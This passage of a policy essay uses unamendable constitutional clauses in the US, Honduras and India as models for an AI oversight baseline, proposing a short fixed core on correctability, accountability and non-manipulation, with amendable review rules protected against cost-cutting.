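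Unamendable clauses can also protect terrible things. Until 1808, the US Constitution barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have stopped it from ever abolishing slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. Unamendable clauses also don't always hold. The constitution of Honduras forbade any change to its one-term limit for presidents, but in 2015 the country's Supreme Court set the limit aside, and the sitting president won a second term.

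India's Supreme Court took a middle position in 1973, when it held that Parliament may amend any article of the constitution but may not destroy its basic structure. An AI baseline could work similarly. Its fixed part would require that people be able to get serious mistakes corrected, that someone be accountable for those mistakes, and that nobody manipulate people or take away their real choices. The rules on who reviews which decisions, and when, would be open to amendment. The fixed part should be short, leave open whether anything besides people matters, and avoid phrases such as "human in the loop", which suit the machines of one decade.

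The amendable part needs protection too, or governments will weaken it whenever money is short. States could agree that an old rule stays in force until a large majority, including a majority of the poorer states, approves a new one. They could also agree that lower costs alone never justify a change. The EU's 2026 decision to postpone its oversight duty, partly to limit costs, would have been hard to justify under that standard. A state that wanted to drop a form of review would also have to publish the results of a trial showing what happened to real people without it.

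Governments could still claim that new evidence justifies a change they want in order to save money, and companies will often run the trials themselves. Microsoft, for example, built both MAI-DxO and the benchmark on which it beat the doctors. The body that approves amendments would therefore need enough money and enough access to the systems to run its own trials.
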